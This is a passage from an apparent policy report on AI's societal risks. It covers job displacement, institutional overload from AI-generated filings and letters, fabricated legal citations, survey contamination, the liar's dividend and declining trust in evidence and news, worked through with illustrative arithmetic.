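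Much depends on whether people will keep an advantage in enough of the remaining and new tasks. A knitting machine could not do its factory's accounts, but a general-purpose model may be able to do some of the new jobs that its adoption creates, including checking the work of other models. The rise in the Remote Labor Index makes this more likely than it seemed in 2024, though total employment does not yet show it happening. At a March event described in The Hamilton Project's *Event recap—AI + work* (2026), Peter Orszag, the chief executive of the investment bank Lazard, said that AI had not affected the labour market much so far but would do so increasingly over the next five years.

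### When lost jobs become a risk to society

Economies lose and create jobs all the time. A labour shock becomes a societal-scale risk when jobs disappear faster than people can move into other work, or when the losses damage something the wider public depends on.

The speed at which AI displaces workers matters most. If an economy can find new work each year for displaced workers equal to 1% of its workforce, unemployment need not rise when AI displaces 0.5% a year, but it rises by a percentage point a year when AI displaces 2%. In May 2025 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Gould's *A weakening labor market* reports that US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, although employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Unemployment would have to rise by about 1.7 percentage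 points a year from that month to reach even 10% by May 2030, the end of Amodei's five-year range. The forecast could still come true, but each year without a large rise means unemployment would have to rise faster in the years left.

Losses also do more damage when they are concentrated. If a country of 100 equally large towns loses 1% of its jobs, every town could lose 1%, or five towns could lose 20% each. The national average is the same in both cases, but in the second, shops in the five towns close and house prices fall, so people who never worked in an exposed occupation lose money too.

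Slow adjustment can protect existing staff but harm newcomers. If a career lasts 40 years, about 2.5% of an occupation's workers retire each year, so employers can shrink it by that much annually without dismissing anyone, by hiring no beginners. The harm to the rest of society comes later. If employers hire a fifth fewer beginners for five years, then a decade later they may lack a fifth of the experienced people they need. A single firm has little reason to prevent this by training more beginners, because competitors can hire them away. Irwin and Brown report that in the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3–8% below its 2021–2026 average in industries with widespread AI use, but hardly changed across the whole economy.

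Students may already be responding to AI's expected effect on jobs. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports that undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly. This measures students' expectations, not job losses. Those expectations can still cause harm if they are wrong, because people who avoid the subject in 2026 won't be available as graduates in 2030. If the jobs do disappear, these students will have avoided a bad investment.

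Public finances are vulnerable to a shift in income from pay to profits because many governments tax pay more heavily. Suppose national income is 100, split equally between pay and profits, and the government takes 30% of pay and 15% of profits, for revenue of 22.5. If 5 units of income move from pay to profits, revenue falls to 21.75, and total income would have to grow by about 3.4% to make up the loss. Spending on unemployment benefits may rise at the same time. A government can change its tax rates, though people whose work is no longer needed may have less political leverage to demand that change.

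Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues that governments should put full employment ahead of cash payments to people who lose their jobs. Irwin and Brown report that he would use revenue from AI's productivity gains to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services. This would help the unemployed sooner than waiting for new occupations to appear, but a graduate who takes a public job as a carer still doesn't gain the experience needed to become a senior programmer.

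## Assessing the load on courts, journals, employers and public offices

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) reports that coding jobs on Freelancer.com attracted an average of 29 applications each before ChatGPT's release and 63 afterwards. Courts, journals and legislators' offices also have to deal with whatever people send them, and the effort of writing used to limit how much arrived. Now that generative AI has reduced that effort, submissions can arrive faster than staff can check them. A good letter is also weaker evidence about its sender than it used to be.

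### What a good letter used to show

A costly signal is a submission that shows effort or ability because it is hard to produce without them. The economist Michael Spence set out the theory in 1973. A cover letter tailored to a job is a costly signal if strong candidates can write it more easily than weak candidates can.

Imagine 100 applicants, of whom 30 would do the job well. Without AI, 24 of those 30 and 14 of the other 70 write a tailored letter, so an employer who picks at random among the tailored letters has a 63% chance of choosing a strong candidate. If AI writes a tailored letter for each of the same 100 applicants, that chance falls to 30%.

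Galdin and Silbert looked for this change in 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs, posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They used a language model to score how well each proposal fitted the job post, and click records to estimate how long workers had spent on it. Before ChatGPT, scoring one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, on jobs where bids ran from $30 to $250. Higher-scoring proposals tended to have taken more effort, and effort predicted whether the worker would finish the job. After ChatGPT's release, employers gave tailoring much less weight, and it no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the site's own AI tool, the better-tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

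The paper's best-known result comes from a simulation in which employers hire the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. The simulation uses data from before ChatGPT and assumes that employers learn nothing from written proposals. In the real market, the share of jobs that ended in completed work stayed at 99% of its earlier level, which suggests that employers coped better than the simulated ones, or that completion is too crude a measure of quality. Even in the simulation, the total loss to workers and employers was only 1%. Workers bore the loss, while employers gained slightly because they paid less.

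*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) used data from the same site and found that the link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51% after the AI tool arrived, while employers relied more on applicants' past work. This puts beginners at a disadvantage, and in Galdin and Silbert's later data, 84% of the workers who applied had never won a job on the site.

### When submissions outgrow the staff

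An employer with 63 applications can stop reading after the twentieth, but many public offices have to deal with every submission, so extra submissions cause delays.

Suppose an office can check 1,200 submissions a month and receives 1,000. If AI-generated submissions add another 1,000 a month, the backlog grows by 800 a month. After six months it reaches 4,800, and a new applicant waits four months for an answer.

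The office then installs a filter that catches 90% of the machine-made submissions and wrongly rejects 5% of the genuine ones. Staff now receive 100 machine-made and 950 genuine submissions a month, 150 fewer than they can check, so the backlog will clear in 32 months. The filter also turns away 50 honest people every month. If half the submissions in the backlog are genuine, running the filter over them as well would cut the wait to about 17 months but reject another 120 honest people.

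The filter may not protect the office for long, because sending more submissions takes almost no effort. Once machine-made submissions reach 2,500 a month, 250 get through the filter and the staff have no spare time left.

Counting submissions can also miss part of the load. If longer, more polished text raises the staff time needed for each submission from ten minutes to twelve, the office's capacity drops from 1,200 submissions to 1,000, even if the number it receives stays the same.

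### People who sue without a lawyer

The US federal courts offer the best data on this kind of load. For years, people without a lawyer brought about 11% of civil cases, excluding those filed by prisoners. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that the share reached 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found a similar rise after analyzing 2.8 million filings. Self-represented plaintiffs brought an average of 4,152 cases per quarter before ChatGPT and 6,423 after it, an increase of 55%.

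Total filings rose by only 3%, partly because cases brought by lawyers declined slightly. The total understates the added work for judges, who have to read self-represented complaints generously and often explain procedures a lawyer would know. These cases also now generate more paperwork. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, the court's record of each motion, response, order and hearing, in the first 180 days of self-represented cases. By the second quarter of 2025, the number per court was 158% above its average before AI.

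Courts have few ways to relieve an overload of cases. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped accepting submissions in February 2023 after receiving five times its usual number, but US federal courts can't refuse cases wholesale, and only Congress can create more permanent judgeships.

The size of AI's contribution to the increase is disputed. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* points out that filings began to rise in 2021, when household debt was growing, and jumped in 2025, when federal agencies were dropping enforcement cases that might have helped the same people. The self-represented share also rose from 10% to 14% between 2008 and 2012, so the earlier record was less flat than Shah and Levy suggest. These are serious alternatives, but Cohen-Sasson found that the share grew by less than 0.1 percentage points a year before ChatGPT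 and about 3 points a year afterwards, and that the surge did not closely track financial hardship.

The Georgetown response also objects to AI detectors, because the one Shah and Levy used had not been benchmarked on legal text. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints from before ChatGPT, which partly answers the objection, but this test is little help in estimating how much AI text the detector missed. It flagged 1% of complaints in 2023 and 18% in early 2026.

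By Cohen-Sasson's measure, AI drafted 13.9% of the free-form complaints in two large categories after ChatGPT's release. If the same share held for all self-represented cases, and nobody would have filed those complaints without AI, AI would account for roughly 890 of the 2,270 extra cases a quarter, or about two-fifths. The true figure could be lower, because some of these people would have sued anyway, or higher, because others may have asked a chatbot for advice and then written the complaint themselves.

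The rise in people going to court has not led to more wins. In MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*, Levy says self-represented litigants still very rarely win. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the complaints that looked AI-drafted, compared with 53.6% of the others. This difference doesn't show that AI spoiled good cases, since people with weak cases may have been more likely to use it. About 39% of the complaints that looked AI-drafted were not dismissed, so a court that rejected them all unread would reject some that deserved a hearing.

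### Invented citations

Court filings that rely on material invented by AI get the headlines, but they are a smaller problem. Damien Charlotin, a French researcher, keeps a database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on such material, usually a case that doesn't exist. It held 2,334 cases in November, when Robert (2026) interviewed him for *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. He logged 462 in the first quarter of the year, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, and mostly credits better AI tools for the decline. "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered," he said.

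The numbers support his claim about scale. About two-thirds of the entries are from the United States. Even if every American entry from the third quarter had come from the federal civil courts, those entries would equal about 0.7% of the cases filed there in a typical quarter. But Charlotin says the database leaves out fakes that no court noticed, and the counts for the most recent quarters may rise as he finds more decisions.

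Vaquill AI (2026), a legal-data company, counted 1,492 US entries in October. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. Only 116 of the lawyers' entries recorded a professional sanction, but newspaper readers can easily mistake the total for the number of lawyers punished.

Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reports complaints from judges that fake citations distract from the merits of a case. A fall in the number of fake citations doesn't necessarily mean less checking, because a clerk can discover in a minute that a case doesn't exist but has to read a real one to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Legal research systems that look up real documents don't remove the problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a study that found errors of this kind in 17–33% of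 their answers.

### Papers, peer reviews and bug reports

Journals receive AI-written papers and sometimes AI-written reviews of them. Weixin Liang and colleagues estimated in 2024 that language models had substantially altered between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews for several AI conferences. Dmitry Kobak and colleagues later estimated that at least 13.5% of biomedical abstracts published in 2024 had been processed with a language model. Both groups based their estimates on changes in word use across whole collections of text. This avoids accusing individuals, but it can't show whether reviewers used AI to tidy up their own judgments or to replace them. Models have improved a great deal since then, so current shares are probably higher.

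Checking has become the bottleneck in research as well. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, most of which they put into more research. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. The respondents also wanted more help verifying AI's output. A backlog of hypotheses is less serious than a backlog of lawsuits, because nobody is waiting for a ruling, but it does harm if weak ideas delay the testing of good ones or if researchers publish without testing. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) identifies how to validate AI-generated ideas as the biggest question for science funders and calls for new ways to sustain peer review.

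Bug-report programmes, which pay people who find security flaws in software, attract guesses because a report takes little effort to submit and might earn a payment. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer tool curl, wrote in July 2025 that about a fifth of the reports it received were AI "slop". Only about 5% of that year's reports had described a genuine vulnerability, so his small team had to read about 20 to find one. He announced the end of the payments in January 2026. But AI agents also find real flaws, so ignoring the reports altogether would be dangerous.

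### Survey answers and letters to legislators

Pollsters have long assumed that anyone who answers coherently and passes a few attention checks is a person. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of such checks. A small number of these could change a close result. If a poll of 1,500 people splits 765 to 735, adding 31 AI respondents who all pick the trailing side reverses the lead.

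Westwood showed that AI chatbots can infiltrate online surveys but did not measure how often they do. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he and others overstate the threat and treat separate risks as one. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found little sign of this so far. Two of its authors work for Prolific, a paid-study site that would suffer if clients stopped trusting its participants, although an outside specialist called the analysis rigorous. Human fraud is an older problem and perhaps still a larger one. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes an international trade in survey accounts and says that apparent bots are often people abroad with poor English.

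Contaminated panels would also distort research on AI. If 5% of the participants in a persuasion experiment were AI agents whose answers never changed, a true effect of 10 points would appear as 9.5 points.

A letter to a legislator used to show that a constituent cared enough to write it. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent letters on six issues to more than 7,100 US state legislators. Students wrote some of the letters, and GPT-3, a much weaker model than today's, wrote the others. Legislators answered 17.3% of the human letters and 15.4% of the machine-written ones, according to Gothamist's *Politicians can’t tell the difference between AI chatbots and human constituents*. Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* reports that response rates did not differ on three of the issues.

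An aide may answer a letter without believing it, and a reply doesn't show how the legislator will vote. The greater danger is that the number of letters will no longer show how many residents hold a view. Five hundred letters against a bill might come from 500 angry residents or from one person using generative AI for an afternoon. If an office responds by ignoring its mail, it also ignores the residents who wrote to it.

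### Does AI undermine institutions as such?

In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, the law professors Hartzog and Silbey (2025) argue that the rule of law, universities and the free press work and adapt because people inside them cooperate, explain their decisions and answer for them. They say AI undermines this by eroding expertise, cutting decision-making short and isolating people from one another. Their paper describes these institutions as "on death row" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, *How AI Destroys Institutions*, 2025). Hendrix (2026), in *Considering How AI Destroys Democratic Institutions*, summarises the problem as one that comes from AI's design and doesn't depend on misuse.

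On this view, clearing the backlog could make matters worse. A benefits office that lets a model decide its cases might answer everyone within a day but, after a few years, employ nobody who understands why the rules produce a cruel result for, say, people with irregular shifts. Figures on filings and fake citations can't show whether staff are losing this understanding. Researchers could test for it by comparing offices that delegate decisions to a model with similar offices that don't, measuring how often appeals succeed and how well staff handle unusual cases without the model.

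However, the thesis goes too far as a claim about AI in general, because some uses seem to strengthen the relationship between an institution and the public. The GovLab's *Conversing with Congress* describes experiments by Kreps and Maurice Jakesch in which more personal, AI-assisted replies raised constituents' trust. Faster processing would also help. If AI cut the time each submission took by 40% without adding errors, the office with 2,000 submissions could check every one and turn nobody away.

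The old barriers weren't fair either. Requiring fluent prose keeps out time-wasters, but it also keeps out a tenant with a good case who writes badly. Cohen-Sasson found that AI-drafted complaints came disproportionately from people who hadn't appeared in the data before, which is consistent with AI letting new people in. In Thomson Reuters' *The tool isn’t the problem*, a judge says, "If you expand access to justice, you expand the demand for delivery of justice." Part of the load therefore comes from wider access, which is a benefit, but nobody has funded the work it creates yet.

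If 200 of the 1,000 machine-made submissions come from people with genuine claims who couldn't have written them alone, the filter rejects 180 of those people as well as the original 50. The office then turns away 230 honest people a month. It has exactly enough staff to check all 1,200 genuine submissions, but it can't tell which ones they are.

### Whom each defence shuts out

Hartzog and Silbey regard the ability to adapt as an institution's real power, and they warn of "institutional dissolution" in a world without rules to restrain AI. Institutions are already adapting, but most of the available defences exclude some people.

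| Defence | What it reduces | Whom it can shut out |
|---|---|---|
| Fee or deposit | Bulk submissions | People with little money |
| Interview or live test | Applicants who can't explain their own submission | Carers, shift workers, people who speak hesitantly or in a second language |
| Identity check | Invented constituents, duplicate survey answers | People without documents, whistleblowers |
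| AI detector | Unedited machine text | Honest people who used AI, or whose prose resembles it |
| Track record | Unknown mass applicants | Beginners |
| Duty to verify citations | Careless filings | People who can't pay for legal databases |
| No more payments for reports | Speculative bug reports | Researchers who live on the payments |
| Standard form | The advantage of polished prose | People whose problem doesn't fit the boxes |

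A fee works best against someone who sends thousands of submissions. If a resident paid $10 to send one letter, a campaign would pay $10,000 to send 1,000. A fee does less to deter a person with a single grievance. Filing a federal lawsuit costs $405, about double the median fee in state courts, yet the number of self-represented cases rose. Courts can waive the fee for people who can't afford it, but someone then has to check the requests.

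Interviews bring back a signal that takes effort to produce, but they also take up the institution's time. The office in the example has 200 hours of checking time a month, enough for 400 half-hour interviews. With 2,000 submissions, it would need another way to choose whom to see, and if it chose by track record, beginners would never be interviewed.

Identity checks suit institutions that need to know how many people hold a view. A legislator may not care whether a constituent used AI to write a letter, as long as the constituent exists and wrote only once. Identity checks help journals and employers much less, because a real person can submit a worthless paper or application under their own name.

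The harm from detectors depends on whose work is in the 5% of genuine submissions they reject. The Georgetown response cites Stanford research in which detectors disproportionately flagged writing by non-native English speakers. If these speakers send 200 of the office's 1,000 genuine submissions but account for half of its 50 wrongful rejections, the filter rejects 12.5% of their genuine submissions and 3.1% of everyone else's. An office that publishes only the 5% average would hide this difference. Staff could look for it by checking a random sample of rejected submissions each month, though this would take up some of the time the filter saved.

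## Assessing the loss of trust in evidence and institutions

When people can't tell real evidence from machine-made fakes, they can stop trusting that kind of evidence altogether. An office can turn away honest people because it no longer trusts letters, and voters, juries and news readers can dismiss genuine recordings. Before the US midterms, *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) reported that experts worried about voters doubting what was real as well as falling for fakes.

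### When less trust is a harm

Trust is a willingness to rely on someone or something, and trustworthiness is deserving that reliance. A loss of trust is harmful only where the trust was deserved. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (Mohamed, 2026) reports that Sudan's national television helped to spread an AI-generated recording of a paramilitary commander conspiring with civilian politicians, although others had already declared it AI-generated. Viewers who then trusted the channel less were right to do so. It would be harmful if they also stopped believing accurate flood warnings from a careful radio station.

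An assessor therefore has to measure trust and trustworthiness separately, and to say what people are trusting:

| What people trust | How to measure their trust | How to measure whether it is deserved |
|---|---|---|
| A clip | Show people genuine and fake clips and ask which are real | Trace where each clip came from |
| A medium, such as online video | Ask how far people believe what they see there | Check a random sample of its content |
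| An institution, such as a court | Ask about confidence, and record whether people use it and accept its decisions | Audit its errors and count the decisions that appeals overturn |

These kinds of trust can change independently. Someone may reject one video of a politician she likes and still believe the evening news, or tell a pollster that she distrusts the courts and still file a lawsuit. Survey questions such as "Do you trust the media?" are vague, because one person may be thinking of a local newspaper and another of a cable channel.

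### The liar's dividend

The liar's dividend is the advantage a person gains by dismissing genuine evidence as fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term in 2019 while writing about deepfakes, which are AI-made recordings of things that never happened. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, describes how Tesla's lawyers argued that a court should not use Elon Musk's recorded remarks about self-driving cars because the recordings could be deepfakes. In September 2025, President Trump said that a video of items being thrown from the White House was made with AI, after his team had indicated it was real, according to an Associated Press report cited in *CivicBench* (2026). Such cases show that people try to dismiss evidence this way, but not how often they succeed.

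*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five survey experiments on whether politicians can keep support by calling a true story false. The experiments ran between February 2021 and November 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Participants watched a video or read a transcript of a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had made an offensive or embarrassing remark. In four of the experiments, the researchers then randomly assigned people to see either no response from the politician or an invented statement that called the story false or the video a deepfake. One version stressed how hard it is to know what is true, and the other blamed political opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

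| False claim, compared with silence | Effect on support, written scandals (standard deviations) | Effect on support, video scandals |
|---|---|---|
| Hard to know what is true | +0.17 | None detected in 2021 or 2022 |
| Opponents are to blame | +0.21 | None detected in 2021, +0.14 in 2022 |

In the first experiment, 44% of people opposed the politician after a written report if the politician stayed silent, compared with 32–34% if the politician made a false claim. Even supporters of the other party became less hostile.

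Claims that a video was a deepfake worked in only one of four tests. That test came later, when 92% of participants had heard of deepfakes, compared with 78% in 2021, so such claims may have been becoming more effective. But it also took place just after an election and used a different pool of participants, and either difference could explain the change.

AI explains little of the results for written scandals, since politicians could call a newspaper story false long before anyone could generate a video. Another of the experiments compared alleging misinformation with simply denying a written scandal, to find out what the allegation adds. Alleging misinformation raised support by 0.10 standard deviations more than apologising did, but by only 0.06 more than a simple denial, and the 0.06 difference could be due to chance. Schiff and colleagues accept that the liar's dividend may be no larger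 than it was in the past. They add that simple denials may also have become more effective, which their experiment couldn't test.

A newer experiment found a clear liar's dividend for video. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 people in Germany genuine footage of a US state politician slurring words, along with a claim that the politician was drunk. Participants then read an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or called the video a deepfake. Compared with those who read the apology, those who read the deepfake claim rated the politician's leadership ability about 1.2 points higher on a seven-point scale and were 0.9 points more inclined to think the video was manipulated.

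This is compatible with the earlier results for video, because Schiff and colleagues compared deepfake claims with silence, while the German study compared them with an apology. An apology confirms the scandal, so part of the gap may arise because confessing lowers a politician's ratings. The belief that the video was fake accounted for only about a sixth of the difference in leadership ratings. Most participants were students, and they were judging foreign politicians they couldn't vote for or against.

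People who know a speaker may be harder to convince that a real recording is fake. In July 2023 the Sudanese politician Mubarak Ardol said that a leaked recording of him was AI-generated, although the evidence indicates that it was authentic. Mohamed examined 105 of the most-liked comments on his post and found that 91.4% expressed distrust and only two (1.9%) accepted his explanation. Many commenters pointed to inside jokes, local slang and overlapping voices that they thought AI could not produce. Newer models can imitate much more, so that reasoning is weaker now. The comments also come only from people who chose to reply, and the most-liked ones may reflect what Ardol's critics liked.

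### What a denial should do to belief

We can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. We compare how often we would see the evidence if the belief were true with how often we would see it if the belief were false.

Suppose 900 of every 1,000 scandalous clips are genuine, so a clip is 90% likely to be genuine before the politician responds. If guilty politicians deny the clip 90% of the time and innocent ones always do, there will be 810 denials from guilty politicians and 100 from innocent ones. After a denial, the clip is still 89% likely to be genuine (810 of 910). The denial lowers the probability by only one percentage point because guilty politicians deny clips almost as often as innocent ones.

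Now suppose people think that only 600 of every 1,000 such clips are genuine. They should expect 540 denials from guilty politicians and 400 from innocent ones, so after a denial they should think the clip is 57% likely to be genuine. About three points of the fall from 90% to 57% come from the denial and the other 30 from the lower starting belief, so the liar gains mainly because people had already heard that recordings can't be trusted.

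This can decide whether a politician survives. Suppose voters desert a politician only when they are at least 75% sure of the offence. A guilty politician then loses voters who are 89% sure but keeps those who are 57% sure. The lower belief also protects innocent people, such as a candidate targeted by a deepfake.

Whether the lower starting belief is a mistake depends on how common fakes are. A starting belief of 90% is right if there is one fake for every nine genuine clips, and 60% is right if there are six for every nine. If fakes have become six times as common relative to genuine clips, the drop to 60% is justified and the harm comes from the forgers. If they haven't, people are doubting evidence that deserved their trust.

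A false denial is more useful when few guilty people make one. If only 20% of guilty politicians denied the clip, perhaps because the rest thought denial was hopeless, there would be 180 lying denials and 100 honest ones, and a denial should lower belief that the clip is real from 90% to 64%. As more liars copy the tactic, a denial becomes weaker evidence of innocence, but the lower starting belief doesn't correct itself in the same way.

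Independent checks can restore much of the lost belief. Suppose an examiner declares 95% of genuine clips authentic and wrongly passes 10% of fakes. If the examiner passes the clip that people thought was 57% likely to be genuine, people should be 93% sure that it is. In one of the experiments by Schiff and colleagues, a fact-check that rejected the politician's claim reduced a small gain in support to almost nothing. But such checks depend on someone paying for the examiner and on voters hearing the result before they vote.

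### Whether warnings make people doubt true content

Warnings meant to lower belief in fakes can also lower belief in other content. Van der Meer, Hameleers and Ohme, cited by Grohmann and colleagues, found that warnings about misinformation can make news in general seem less credible. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), people read a policy article with or without a label saying that AI was involved. The label made the article seem less accurate, but its other effects were limited.

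*The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* (2026) found that a deepfake video still influenced people who believed a warning that it was fake.

Political loyalty affects which true content people reject. Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) found in *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media* that people often mistook authentic videos for deepfakes when the videos showed a politician from their own party in a scandal. General advice to be sceptical may give people a respectable reason to dismiss what they didn't want to see.

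An assessor should test a warning on both true and false items. Suppose that people believe 80% of true posts and 60% of false ones without a warning, and 70% and 40% with it. The gap between the two rates widens from 20 to 30 percentage points, so people have become better at telling true from false. But if 950 of every 1,000 posts in their feed are true, they reject 95 more true posts and only 10 more false ones. This may be worthwhile if the false posts sell fake cancer cures and the true ones are celebrity news. A study that tested only false posts would have found that belief in them fell by a third, but would have missed the fall in belief in true posts.

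### Could a society stop believing recordings?

Ferrara (2026) argues in *The Generative AI Paradox* that as synthetic content spreads and becomes harder to recognise, societies may rationally discount digital evidence altogether. A familiar voice or a realistic document, like a tailored cover letter, is weaker evidence once it is easy to produce, so institutions have to check things they used to accept on trust. Ferrara calls this extra burden an "epistemic tax" and expects it to fall hardest on people without lawyers, specialist tools or verified identities.

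In a fraud in Hong Kong, an employee joined a video meeting with what appeared to be senior colleagues and then authorised large transfers to criminals. A company could respond by phoning a known number before each payment. If it makes 10,000 payments a year and each call lasts five minutes, the calls would take more than 830 hours of staff time a year, about half a full-time job, even if nobody attempts fraud.

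There is a strong argument for discounting some digital evidence, but not for dismissing it altogether. Suppose a camera would catch a bribe in 20% of the cases where one took place, and a forger would produce a similar clip in 2% of the cases where none did. A clip then multiplies the odds that a bribe took place by ten. If forgers produced clips in 10% of the innocent cases, a clip would still double the odds. It would become worthless as evidence only if clips were as common for innocent people as for guilty ones. A rational public would also doubt an anonymous upload more than footage from a reporter who was in the room.

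Ferrara presents no new data but makes testable predictions. Ferrara expects people to rely more on authenticated channels, institutions to spend more on checking, corrections to take longer to reach those who saw the false claim, and more people to deny genuine evidence in high-profile cases. A rise in denials could simply reflect a rise in fakes, so to test the last prediction, researchers would have to establish which of the disputed recordings were genuine.

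The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) also states that AI can erode the shared reality that democratic debate requires, in three ways. People gradually lose the collective ability to tell truth from falsehood, liars can deny real evidence more easily, and AI-generated content simulates public agreement that doesn't exist.

The panel's 40 members broadly agree on this, but their agreement does not show how far the damage has gone. In its list of evidence gaps, the same document says that the path from individuals' dealings with AI to effects on a whole society "remains poorly understood", and that existing evidence consists of snapshots. It also refers to documented cases of deepfakes heavily influencing elections, but later says that experts dispute whether recent examples were AI-enabled interference at all.

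The experiments on the liar's dividend don't fill the gap. Schiff and colleagues found no effect of false claims on trust in the media compared with silence. Trust was 0.12 standard deviations lower after a false claim than after an apology, perhaps because an apology confirms that the journalists were right. Grohmann and colleagues found no direct effect either. Participants who thought the genuine video was fake tended to trust the media less, but their distrust of the media may have made them suspicious of the video. Both teams tested a single false claim, and years of repeated claims might have a different effect.

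### A decline that began before generative AI

Americans' trust in the news was falling long before ChatGPT. The polling company Gallup asks them how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The share with at least a fair amount of trust was 72% in 1976, 45% in 2018, 34% in autumn 2022 (just before ChatGPT's release) and 28% in 2025.

Whether the latest fall in trust looks unusual depends on the trend we compare it with. From 1976 to 2022, trust fell by an average of 0.8 percentage points a year. At that rate, it would have been about 31.5% in 2025. The actual figure was about 28%, and a critic could blame AI for the difference. But from 2018 to 2022, trust fell by 2.75 points a year, which would have left it at about 26% in 2025. Compared with those years, trust fell slightly more slowly after generative AI arrived. Neither comparison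 isolates the effect of AI, because political conflict, newspaper layoffs and social media habits were also changing.

Comparing different kinds of trust would be more informative. If AI is responsible, trust should fall faster for things it can forge than for things it can't. Suppose a yearly survey finds that trust in online video fell from 50% to 35%, while trust in what people hear at a public meeting in their own town fell from 60% to 55%. The 10-point difference between these declines is a better estimate of AI's effect than the full 15-point fall in trust in video. It is probably still too high, because older tricks, such as false captions, also damage trust in video but not in meetings. Researchers could refine the estimate by comparing places where people encounter many AI fakes with similar places where they encounter few.

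Even if a study measured a fall in trust well, researchers would still have to compare it with the change in the content's accuracy. If the share of genuine clips in people's feeds had dropped by the same amount, viewers would have lowered their trust correctly.

### AI answers and the income of news publishers

AI can also make institutions less trustworthy by taking away the money they need to do careful work. News publishers earn advertising income and find new subscribers when people click through from a search page. If an AI summary answers the question, fewer people click. The United Nations panel discusses this in only one sentence, saying that AI-mediated news "may also affect the financial sustainability of journalism".

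Some evidence suggests that people click on fewer search results when they see an AI summary. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of their visits to Google results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. The summaries may not cause all of this difference, because they appear more often for questions that a short answer can settle.

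Suppose a publisher gets 40% of its income from readers who arrive through search. If AI summaries appear on half of the relevant searches and the click rate on those searches falls from 15% to 8%, the publisher loes about 23% of its search visitors and 9% of its income. A newsroom of 100 people that cut its staff in proportion would lose nine. A publisher that gets only 10% of its income from search would lose about 2% of its income. Licensing fees from AI companies could make up part of the loss, and journalists who use AI may get more done.

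Newsroom job cuts would weaken the checks that make recordings believable. Lead Stories got a denial from the real former student in the Talarico case because someone there did the reporting. With fewer reporters, more rumours go unexamined, and chatbots do worst on subjects that few reliable sources have covered. In this way, AI summaries could reduce the reporting they summarise.

Newspapers were losing advertising to search engines and social media for years before AI summaries existed, so a closure in 2026 is weak evidence by itself that the summaries caused it. An assessor could compare publishers that depended heavily on search with others that had similar finances but reached readers by subscription or email, tracking both groups from before the summaries appeared. Besides income, the assessor could record how many reporters each publisher employs and how many errors a random sample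 of its articles contains. If the search-dependent publishers start to make more errors, readers will have good reason to trust them less.

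## Adding the risks up and ranking them

If a newspaper lays off a reporter because AI summaries have taken its readers, an assessor could count the loss twice, under work and under trust. Careful definitions can prevent this double counting. A harder problem is that one harm can make another more likely or more severe.

### Whether the harms are independent

Suppose that false information, persuasion, job losses and overloaded institutions each have a 10% chance of causing a national crisis in a given year. If the crises are independent, there is a 34% chance of at least one and a one in 10,000 chance of all four. If they share a cause, such as a sudden improvement in models, and always happen together, the chance of at least one and the chance of all four are both 10%. The expected number of crises is 0.4 a year in either case, so adding up the expected losses does not show the difference.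 That total is also too low if each crisis does more damage when the others are under way.

Errors can be linked as well. *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites Condorcet's jury theorem, an 18th-century result about majority votes. If 1,001 voters each have a 55% chance of being right and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right 99.9% of the time. If they all take their answer from one chatbot that is right 55% of the time, the majority is also right only 55% of the time. Voters have always shared newspapers and broadcasters, but rivals can publicly challenge a false broadcast, while a chatbot's answer is seen only by the person who asked.

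### From lost jobs to lower trust

The following chain uses invented numbers and the tax rates from the earlier example, 30% on pay and 15% on profits:

1. AI replaces workers, and 5% of national income moves from pay to profits. Tax revenue falls by 3.3%.
2. The government cuts every office's budget by 3.3%. A benefits office that could decide 1,200 claims a month can now decide 1,160.
3. People who have lost their jobs raise the number of claims from 1,150 a month to 1,196. The office could have coped with either the cut or the extra claims, but with both, its backlog grows by 36 claims a month.
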